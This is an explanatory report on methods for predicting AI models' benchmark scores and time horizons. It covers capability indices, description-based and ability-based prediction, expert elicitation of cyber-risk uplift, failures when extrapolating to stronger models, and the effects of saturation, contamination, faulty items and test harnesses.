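An error of 0.49 in the logarithm means the prediction in hours is off by a factor of e^0.49, or about 1.6. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one prediction in twenty will be off by a factor of more than 2.6. Epoch AI's predictions missed by factors of 1.3, 1.7 and 1.9, which is about what you would expect from an R² of 0.92.

The index values are uncertain too. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro is 6.8 points wide. Epoch AI says that when the index launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the top of the interval implies a horizon about 2.6 times as long as the bottom does.

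A high R² can also result from too little data. Ho and colleagues got an R² of 0.97 using only FrontierMath scores, but they discount it because only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a METR result. The forecaster had eight models to fit the line and only a few scores for each new one. The R² above 0.99 for Anthropic's index measures how closely the line fits models whose horizons the consultant already knew, so it doesn't show that predictions for a new model would be as accurate.

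Anthropic later published new index values alongside Claude Opus 4.8, apparently calculated from 11 evaluations instead of 25. When the consultant refitted the line, the change in benchmarks lowered both predictions for Mythos Preview by about 16%, from 40.3 to 33.8 hours and from 5.5 to 4.6 hours.

With so few scores, leaving out a bad one could raise an estimate considerably. The forecaster suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen to publish results favorable to their models. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by running some tests itself and collecting other results from independent leaderboards, but on launch day the developer's own scores may be the only ones available.

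A single number also doesn't capture differences between developers. For example, Epoch AI found that Claude models are strong at agent tasks. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so you would expect a general index to underestimate Claude models and overestimate Gemini models, as Epoch AI's did in December.

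The forecaster's narrower index offers some support for this explanation. Among the models used to fit it, Anthropic's had slightly shorter horizons than the line implied, so the underestimate seems to disappear when the index mostly covers agents and reasoning. But eight models are too few to be sure. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the software index may be a better starting point for predicting METR's results.

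### Do the units mean anything?

Critics object that an index point has no natural meaning. The same model, GPT-5, had a value of 2.65 on the original scale and has 150 on the current one. Temperature scales also use arbitrary numbers, but a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. The critics doubt that a rise of one index point is the same gain in capability anywhere on the index.

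The logistic curve determines the spacing of the scale. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%, because each raises the log-odds by about 1. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and put the models in much the same order, but with different distances between them. Similarly, the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130.

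Epoch AI agrees that an index value means nothing by itself but says that differences between models are meaningful. It says that a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. Ho and colleagues suggest describing gaps by comparing them with gaps between familiar models. By their estimates, the gap between GPT-4 and o1-mini is about half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

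The objection hardly matters for predicting a missing benchmark score, because the units cancel out. If Epoch AI doubled every capability and difficulty value and halved every slope, all the expected scores would stay the same. The objection matters more for claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down, because those claims assume that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

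It also matters for predicting time horizons, because the straight-line relationship between the index and the logarithm of the horizon depends on how the scale spaces the models. With different spacing, the relationship might be curved. The two versions could agree closely for models METR has already measured and still give very different horizons for a stronger model such as Mythos Preview.

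## What can be done when no model has ever been scored on the task?

A hospital that writes new triage cases from its own records can't use any of the methods described so far, because they all need scores on the target task. A family adjustment needs one score as an anchor, while matrix completion and the ECI need several to estimate the task's difficulty.

The expected score depends heavily on the missing difficulty. For a new model with an ECI of 150 and cases with a slope of 0.1, it would be 73% at a difficulty of 140, 50% at 150 and 27% at 160. Measuring the model's capability more precisely wouldn't help the hospital choose between these figures. The hospital also has no earlier result to back-test its estimate against.

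Without scores on the task, researchers have to estimate its difficulty from other information. They have tried using written descriptions of the task, ratings of the abilities it requires, and expert judgement.

### Predicting a score from a description

Zeng and Papailiopoulos showed GPT-5.5 how similar models had done on the same benchmark when they asked it to guess hidden scores. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave each predictor only a description of a test and asked it to estimate what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored.

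The researchers collected 2,290 published scores from 1,519 papers. For each score, a language model read the paper that reported it and the paper that introduced the dataset, then wrote a description of the task, the source of the data, the scoring rule, the prompting method and any signs of difficulty, such as the number of answer options. It left out the dataset's name and all numerical results. The researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100.

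The best predictor, GPT-5, had a mean error of 14.7 points on scores from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points on scores from 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0. An analyst with a new task wouldn't know that average, so the comparison slightly understates GPT-5's advantage. The open model Qwen3-32B had an error of 19.6 in both periods. Two simpler methods, which looked for descriptions with similar wording, did only slightly better than guessing the average.

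An error of 15 points is large. Wang and colleagues' system, which had some scores to work from, had a mean error of less than 6 points, although on different tests. People may not do much better from descriptions alone. In a small trial, seven PhD students specialising in language processing and machine learning made 140 predictions with a mean error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 did better on the same items.

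GPT-5 was more useful for deciding which of two tests was harder. Park and colleagues paired parts of the same dataset on which the same model had been scored, with the same prompting and scoring rule. GPT-5 identified the harder part of each pair much more often than chance, particularly when the true scores were far apart. A hospital with two sets of cases could therefore get a reasonable idea of which will be harder for a model, without learning its score on either.

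### Did GPT-5 remember the answers?

Many of the scores were on the internet before OpenAI trained GPT-5, so the model could have identified a test from its description and reproduced the score. Removing the names makes this harder but not impossible. Park and colleagues checked 60 descriptions by hand and found that 59 adequately hid the dataset's identity and none revealed the score.

The 2025 scores came from papers published after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff, and its error on them was almost the same as on the older scores. The researchers first let GPT-5 look for related papers with its built-in web search, but an audit found that this made about 70% of the papers behind the scores identifiable. They then switched to their own search tool, which excluded those papers.

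In a final test, GPT-5 predicted 79 scores from 52 newly released papers before search engines had indexed the papers. Its error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average. This is the best evidence that GPT-5 wasn't simply remembering results, though 79 scores is a small sample.

A subtler problem is that the language model that wrote each description had access to the finished paper, so its choice of details could reflect how the experiment turned out. A hospital would have to write its description before seeing any results and might not know which details matter. The researchers acknowledge that their descriptions differ from real early proposals.

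### Where description-based estimates go wrong

Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 largest prediction errors on tests scored by accuracy. In 34 of them, the predicted score was too close to the score expected from random guessing. In 32, GPT-5 underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps. In another 22, it assumed that a model's general ability would carry over equally well to every task.

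An estimate of how well a model does triage could easily be too high because errors accumulate across steps. If the model has to ask about symptoms, interpret the replies and then choose a course of action, each step may sound easy in a description, but the model is much less likely to get all three right than any one of them.

GPT-5 does respond to some obvious features of a task. When the researchers changed only the number of answer options, from 2 to 20, in 50 task descriptions, its predictions fell by an average of 15.6 points. But they didn't run the altered tests, so nobody knows whether actual scores would have fallen by the same amount.

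They also asked for a confidence rating with each prediction. Predictions with higher ratings tended to be more accurate, and on the newly released papers the 23 predictions with confidence above 50% had a mean error of 9.3 points. Park and colleagues say that their results don't establish that the ratings are calibrated, which would mean, for example, that predictions with a confidence of 70% turn out to be right about 70% of the time. The hospital could use the ratings to decide which estimates to distrust, but not to put an error range around an estimate.

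The study's biggest limitation for estimating what a newer model can do is that all its scores come from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GPT-5 was predicting the scores of older models, about which much had been written. The study doesn't test whether GPT-5 could predict the scores of a model released after GPT-5 was trained.

The hospital could instead estimate GPT-4o's score from a description and use that as an anchor. Suppose the estimate is 65%. If it were off by 15 points, GPT-4o's true score would be 50% or 80%. Adding a family gap of 0.98 in log-odds would then give 73% or 91% for the newer model, before allowing for any error in the gap.

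### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

Another approach is to rate each question separately instead of describing the test as a whole. Each question is rated by the level it requires of several abilities, and these levels are compared with the model's measured levels. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2.

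*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system of this kind called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. Getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate rating measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

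A language model used written rules to rate 16,108 questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, on each scale. The researchers ran 15 models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. They measured success at each level using only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that those demands would not distort the result.

The ability levels in a model's ADeLe profile depend only on that model's own answers, so they stay the same when an analyst adds other models to the data, whereas an ECI value or a principal component can change.

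Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, for each model. Each forest learned from the model's right and wrong answers how the 19 ratings relate to success, then estimated the probability that the model would answer each new question correctly. To estimate a model's score on the hospital's cases, an analyst would have a language model rate every case, use the forest to calculate the probability of success on each one and average the probabilities.

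### What an AUC does and doesn't measure

Researchers usually judge such predictions by their AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. The AUC is 0.5 for a method that can't tell the questions apart and 1 for a method that always ranks them correctly.

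A method with a high AUC can still get the overall score wrong. If it predicts success rates of 90% and 60% for two groups of questions, halving both predictions to 45% and 30% leaves the AUC unchanged but halves the estimated score, so the hospital also needs good calibration. To check calibration, researchers group questions with similar predicted probabilities and compare each group's average prediction with the share the model got right. The average gap is the calibration error.

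Zhou and colleagues tested both, with these averages across the 15 models (stronger models count for more):

| Questions being predicted | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

The last row is closest to the hospital's situation, because the random forest was trained without any questions from the benchmark it was predicting. A language model trained to predict success directly from the text of each question did worse there, with an AUC of 0.69 and a calibration error of 12 points.

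Predictions worsened more for reasoning models. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very hard questions and partly to combinations of demands that their 20 benchmarks don't cover. Only about 300 questions involve understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, and few involve conversations or other interaction, though a hospital's cases could need both.

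The calibration error of 4 points is encouraging, but it summarises predictions for many benchmarks. The error in the estimated score for a single new benchmark could be much larger.

The analyst also has to run the new model on the ADeLe questions, or on a smaller selection that gives nearly the same profiles. Anyone who can do that can usually run it on the hospital's cases too, so the method saves work mainly when somebody has already published the model's profile, or when the cases are much more expensive to grade than the ADeLe questions.

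### Finer abilities, but no levels of difficulty

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divided mathematics into 35 abilities, including knowledge of subjects such as algebra and skills such as solving problems in several steps. A language model marked which abilities each question requires, and experts checked a sample of its work. The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 models from their answers to these questions, using a version of item response theory that allows for many abilities instead of one.

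The study tested the method by estimating models' abilities from one maths benchmark and predicting which questions they would answer correctly on another. Its abstract gives an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86 for these predictions, but its detailed results give 0.77 to 0.81. Even in the lower range, the method ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong in roughly four out of five pairs. Within a single benchmark, the reported AUC was 0.80 to 0.89. Separate tests in physics, chemistry and computer science gave AUCs between 0.77 and 0.79.

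The comparison methods were easy to beat. One used the model's overall accuracy and another used a single ability, and both gave every new question the same chance of success, so their AUC had to be 0.5.

The ability labels are also only "required" or "not required", and Zhang and colleagues set the difficulty of new questions to a fixed middle value. A school exercise and an olympiad problem that require the same abilities would therefore get the same prediction. The method may be good at identifying the questions on a test where a model is most likely to fail, but it cannot detect that the whole test is unusually hard. ADeLe is the better choice for estimating a score because its levels address this problem.

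The two studies checked their predictions against models' graded answers to benchmark questions, not against results from a workplace, such as how patients fare with a model's help.

### Asking experts what a benchmark score means

Sometimes the goal is to predict an event in the world rather than a test score. Nobody can calculate from a benchmark alone how much a model would help a criminal group, so researchers have asked security experts to estimate this from benchmark results.

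For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour online workshop on a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large company. The experts considered only one step of the attack, developing and deploying malicious software. Forecasters in an earlier study had estimated that the group had a 25% chance of completing that step without a language model.

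The workshop used Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained security puzzles that uses the fastest human team's solving time as a measure of each puzzle's difficulty. The organisers picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the group would be to succeed with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

Of twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered throughout. The organisers later excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two groups. They had about 15 minutes per puzzle to write down an estimate, discuss it with their group and revise it. These were their revised answers, including those that the two excluded experts gave for the first two puzzles:

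| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

The groups agreed about weak models but disagreed sharply about strong ones. For the hardest puzzle, the five answers averaged 58%, but none was within 11 points of that. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real operations involve many connected problems that puzzles leave out, and that few criminals would know how to use the model well.

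Asking more experts would make the average more stable but would not settle that dispute, which is about what Cybench measures. Uplift studies, in which people attempt realistic work with and without a model, would be more informative, and Murray and colleagues recommend them.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the organisers asked the question. Experts weren't sure whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or just once, or how well defended the company was. Several also felt pushed to raise their estimates as the puzzles got harder. The workshop recorded expert opinion at different levels of capability, but the organisers didn't compare the estimates with the success of real attacks.

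### From one step to a whole scenario

In December 2025, many of the same researchers published a fuller approach. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, choose a scenario, break it into parts and estimate each part without AI. They then select benchmarks relevant to those parts, ask experts how the estimates would change at different levels of benchmark performance, and combine the answers. In its simplest form, the calculation is

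expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If an attack has several steps that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. With three steps at 50%, 40% and 60%, the attack has a 12% chance of success. A model that raises the middle step to 60% raises the total to 18%, which increases the expected harm by half even if nothing else changes.

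The disagreement in the workshop affects the estimated harm. By the same arithmetic, a model that raised the chance for one step from 25% to Group B's 38% would multiply the expected harm by 1.5, while one that raised it to Group A's average of 72% would multiply the harm by 2.9. A model could also attract more attackers or let each of them make more attempts, so in this method experts estimate those quantities separately.

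The newer method fixes some of the workshop's problems. It defines "solving" a task as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Experts give their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible totals that reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreements.

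Once the experts have finished, an analyst can look up a new model's benchmark score and read off an estimate without consulting them again. But the first round can take experts up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, using Cybench and a second security benchmark, BountyBench. Nine experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario. For wider coverage, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

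In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts but often expected smaller increases in the quantities. They also expressed less uncertainty, but this does not mean they were more accurate. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage.

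### Has anyone checked the risk estimates against real attacks?

Murray and colleagues tested parts of the procedure. They changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities that they sent to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a knowledgeable reviewer can catch errors in the estimates made without AI. They also found that simulated experts gave similar estimates whether they saw a model's results on Cybench or on BountyBench, but the researchers point out that two consistent estimates can both be wrong.

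They leave comparison with real outcomes for future work. One plan is to publish predictions before an uplift study and check them against its results. Another is to look for predicted changes in security companies' records of attacks. For example, one of their scenarios implies a large rise in a type of ransomware attack once models can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect a rise that large to be visible.

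Attack records won't provide a clean test of a risk model's predictions, because AI models, attackers and defences all change at the same time. A rise in attacks could have causes other than AI, and better defences could hide a real increase in what attackers can do. The records could still reveal a large error. If a risk model implied ten times as much damage and yearly losses hardly changed, researchers would have good reason to revise it.

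The hospital could use the same procedure and ask doctors how well a model that handles certain HealthBench conversations would do on the hospital's cases. Unlike the security researchers, it could then run the model on a few dozen of those cases to see how far off the doctors' estimates were.

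## Why do estimates get worse for the strongest new models?

Running a new model on a few dozen cases would give the hospital a rough score. Researchers have devised many ways to make such a score more accurate by comparing the new model's answers with the full results of models tested earlier. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 methods of estimating a full score from a small sample. Most worked well when the new model resembled the earlier models but badly when it was stronger than all of them.

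### Interpolation and extrapolation

The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, each with results on every item for at least 84 models. The researchers treated some models as already tested and the rest as new. To estimate a new model's score on a whole benchmark, a method could use all the results of the tested models but the new model's results on no more than 50 items.

In the first experiment, the researchers chose the new models at random, so most fell between weaker and stronger tested models, and estimating their performance was interpolation. In the second, the tested models were the weakest half of the group and the new models were the strongest 30%, so every estimate required extrapolation beyond the strongest tested model.

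These were the average errors in points for five of the methods, using 50 items:

| Method | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory plus a weighted sample | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected sample average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The first method reports the share of 50 random items that the new model got right. Regression also starts from 50 random items, but it uses the tested models' results to estimate how scores on those items relate to the full score. Compared with the first method, regression reduced the error by an average of 37% across the benchmarks for interpolation but roughly tripled it for extrapolation.

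One reason shows up in an extreme case, where the sample includes ten hard items that none of the tested models solved. The regression has no data on how solving them relates to the full score, so it gives them no weight. A stronger model that solves all ten gets no credit for them, and its estimated score is too low. Adding items doesn't fix this. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points, while the plain average was off by 2.0.

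The plain average held up because it doesn't use the other models at all. Its standard error depends only on the new model's true score, p, and the number of items, n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true score of 80% and 50 items, that is 5.7 points, which corresponds to an average miss of about 4.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a corrected average, using a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It allows for the chance that the sample was unusually easy or hard. A regression learns from the 50 known results how the new model's success on an item relates to which tested models solved it, then predicts its success on every item in the benchmark. If the benchmark has N items and the sample has n,

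estimate = sample average + (N − n)/N × (predicted average on the other items − predicted average on the sample)

Suppose a new model solves 70% of a 50-item sample from a benchmark of 1,000 items. The regression predicts 72% on the sample and 66% on the other 950 items, which suggests the sample was easier than the rest. The estimate is 70 + 0.95 × (66 − 72), or 64.3%. If the regression has learned nothing useful, its two predictions will usually be close, and the estimate will stay near 70%.

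AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the extrapolation experiment, but it reduced the error by only 12.6% on average. With 200 items the gain shrank to 2.3%. Even for interpolation, none of the methods did better overall than a plain random sample with twice as many items.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern on seven language benchmarks, using 30 tested models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. Their best method was off by an average of 1.5 points for models like those it had learned from and 10.5 points for stronger ones. A random sample of questions was off by 2.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. The reported rank correlations imply that the best method also ranked stronger models less accurately, putting about 92% of pairs in the right order in the first group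 but only about 76% among the stronger models.

They then held out one model family at a time but kept other developers' models of varied strength in the data. The best method's average error stayed at 1.5 points. The test covered only five families, but it suggests that a model's unusual strength hurts estimates more than an unfamiliar developer does.

All these methods used the new model's results on part of the target benchmark. The clinic manager has only results from other tests, and BenchPress had no results from the target benchmark either when Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it on newly released models. Zhang and colleagues therefore didn't measure how far off her estimate would be, but her task is harder than the one at which most of these methods failed.

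### Forecasts of agent scores

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the best score on a benchmark at a future date. The two most accurate used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that measure to a benchmark score. The measure was either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

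For the back-test, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 8.2 points using principal components, 9.5 using Elo ratings, and 12.5 when predicting the score directly from the release date. The back-test included few of these top models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

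The researchers then used the Elo method to forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. On RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, a score of 1 matches the human experts' baseline.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result found for late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 89% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The SWE-bench and RE-Bench results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The Cybench result for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles, but Opus 4.5 would still have scored 78% if it had failed the other five. The RE-Bench comparison is less fair, because the forecast used results from testers who put little effort into elicitation.

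Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best agents would reach 90% on Cybench, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had fitted them mainly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length. That could explain the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was too high.

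Human forecasters made some of the same mistakes as the formulas. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, slightly further off than the Elo method's, although the median of 1.1 for RE-Bench was almost exactly right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group's own scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that Cybench scores rose faster than the survey's combined forecast. Since people and formulas missed in the same direction on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, part of the error probably comes from the benchmarks themselves. The time-horizon predictions based on capability indices were also too high in some cases and too low in others.

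### Tests that have become too easy

Cybench is now almost useless as a related benchmark for the strongest models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on the 35 puzzles Anthropic used, so the family gap between them is zero, but METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. When both models score 100%, the benchmark can't measure any improvement, and the estimate for the newer model is too low. Scores close to 100% make this problem easy to detect before making the estimate.

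Even when a model gets a perfect score, its transcripts record how it reached its answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts could reveal differences between models that scores no longer show. The study used models from one half-year as a reference and tried to predict the ability of the next half-year's models on harder items. It used only transcripts of items that the new model and the three best reference models had all solved.

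In the best method, a language model compared two models' transcripts and judged which came from the more capable one. For 16 new models, this method's mean squared error on the study's ability scale was 0.26, versus 1.37 for assuming every new model was as able as the average reference model. Unlike the other methods in the study, it got no worse as the new models' lead over the reference models grew. On coding, it was also more accurate than the average-model assumption for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though their transcripts left out their reasoning.

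The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in maths or science. When the researchers repeated the maths and science tests on earlier periods, the method failed to beat the simple assumption in four out of ten. An analyst also needs transcripts from both models, not just their scores, though one third of each transcript was often enough to beat the simple assumption.

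### Tests with faulty items

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It chose these 138 because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

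Weak models fail many of the faulty tasks anyway, so the faults hardly affect their scores. A strong model passes most of the other tasks, so the faulty ones make up a larger share of its failures. If the related benchmark has the faults, it hides part of the strong model's improvement and the estimate is too low. If the target task has them, the estimate is too high, because the method assumes the model can keep gaining points that aren't available. Pimpale and colleagues' curve for SWE-bench Verified rose towards 100%, which may be one reason their forecast was too high.

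The faults don't set a firm limit, however. Mythos 5's reported score of 95.5% means it failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 59 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of the tests may accept one correct solution and reject another. The model may also have seen the expected solutions, since the audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

An analyst can sometimes spot faulty items in advance by looking for items that strong models from several developers all fail. An expert still has to check whether each of these items is faulty or just hard, and few analysts have access to item-by-item results.

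### Questions seen in training

Contamination usually makes the estimate too high, because the newer model gains points on the related benchmark that it won't gain on an unfamiliar target task. Suppose two equally capable models would each score 60% on a test, but the newer one has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions. It scores 68%, so the apparent gap is 0.35 in log-odds. Adding that gap to an anchor of 40% gives an estimate of 49%, although the newer model is no better.

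Newer models have often had more exposure to a public test's questions and solutions, because these had been online for longer when their training began. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents, included GPT-4o partly because it shows less contamination on SWE-bench Verified than later models do. Part of the 41.7-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on that benchmark may therefore come from GPT-5's greater familiarity with the questions. If the older model is the contaminated one, the estimate for the newer model is too low rather than too high.

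Outsiders can rarely detect contamination before making an estimate, and developers sometimes describe their own training data wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the only ARC-AGI-1 puzzles used in training were the public training puzzles. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with scores on a semi-private set, which it had not used for training. Scores on hidden or newly written questions are the best protection, though a new test may also be harder than the old one, as with ExploitBench.

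### Scores that developers don't publish

Developers have a reason to publish only their models' best scores. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google's brief account of testing Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic's much longer report on Opus 4.5 did the same in several places. Companies can have other reasons for withholding a result, such as safety, so a missing score doesn't prove the model did badly.

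Nobody outside a company can measure how much its choice of which results to publish raises an estimate, but a simple calculation gives an idea. Suppose a model's results are normally distributed around its general level with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the better half, the published average will be about 4 points too high, and an estimate based on it will also be too high.

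The error can be larger if the developer ran the target benchmark but left out the score, since it may have done so because the score was low. The main back-test of BenchPress couldn't test for this problem because Zeng and Papailiopoulos could hide and predict only published scores. An analyst can look for benchmarks that a developer reported for the previous model but not for the new one. Such a gap may mean the new model scored poorly, but developers also drop benchmarks that have become too easy.

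### New kinds of training

Around the start of 2025, several developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were hard for the transcript method to estimate because its reference models included nothing similar. In maths, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three new models of the older type and 6.20 for five reasoning models. It underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, compared with a typical error of about half a unit for the other three.

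The length of the reasoning text doesn't fully explain the failure. When the researchers removed that text, the error fell to 3.37, which was still far above the error for the other models. With so few models, the fall could be due to chance. The judge had learned how transcripts related to ability in one kind of model, and that relationship was different in the next kind.

A new training method tends to make estimates too low for the skills it improves most and too high for those it improves least. For example, estimates would tend to be too high for Claude Opus 5's ability to exploit software flaws, which lagged well behind Mythos 5's. An analyst can learn from a developer's announcement that the training has changed, and in Opus 5's case even which skill to distrust, but not how large the error will be. To judge that, she needs at least a few results from the new kind of model on something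 close to the target task.

### A different harness

Changing the harness can affect a score more than moving to a new generation of models. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the same model on the same day: 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context during a long task. An analyst who mistook this difference for a family gap would turn a 40% anchor into an estimate of 99.7%.

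The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. If the older model was scored on the standard harness, an estimate that starts from 99.9% will be too high for anyone using ordinary software. But an estimate based on 62.7% could be too low for a user whose software has features similar to OpenAI's.

Coding scores differ in the same way. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran models from several developers through a common harness, SWE-Agent, on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54%, compared with its reported score of 74.5% on the benchmark. With only 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, solved none, while its sibling DeepSeek V3 solved 24%. R1 probably scored zero because it worked badly with the harness, not because it couldn't fix any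 of the bugs. A harness built for older models can therefore make the estimate for a new one too low.

The number of attempts also affects the estimate. Anthropic found that even models several generations old performed impressively when it ran its cybersecurity tests many times. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. Comparing an older model's single attempt with a newer model's best of ten would make the estimate far too high.

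Analysts can often detect these differences beforehand, because careful testers state the harness and the number of attempts. Correcting for the differences is harder, because analysts can't use the published scores to separate the newer model's improvement from the effect of its harness unless someone has run both models under the same conditions.

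## How is the uncertainty of an estimate worked out?

In the invented example, an older model scored 40% on the target task, and shifting its log-odds by the family gap gave an estimate of 64% for its successor. To judge whether a true score of 50% would be surprising, an analyst lists the possible errors, estimates the size of each in log-odds, and combines them into a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the newer model's actual score with a stated probability.

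### Five sources of error

The anchor result has sampling error. The older model scored 40% on one set of items and would probably have scored slightly higher or lower on another set of the same kind. The family gap also has sampling error because it is the difference between two measured scores.

The slope is also uncertain, and the figure of 64% assumes that it is exactly 1.

Even if the slope is right, the newer model can depart from the usual pattern on a particular task, as GPT-6 Astra did when it improved unusually fast at business tasks. The *task-specific spread* is the typical size of this departure, measured in log-odds.

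Finally, the testers may have elicited the two models' performance differently. A better harness alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by more than the invented example's family gap of 0.98.

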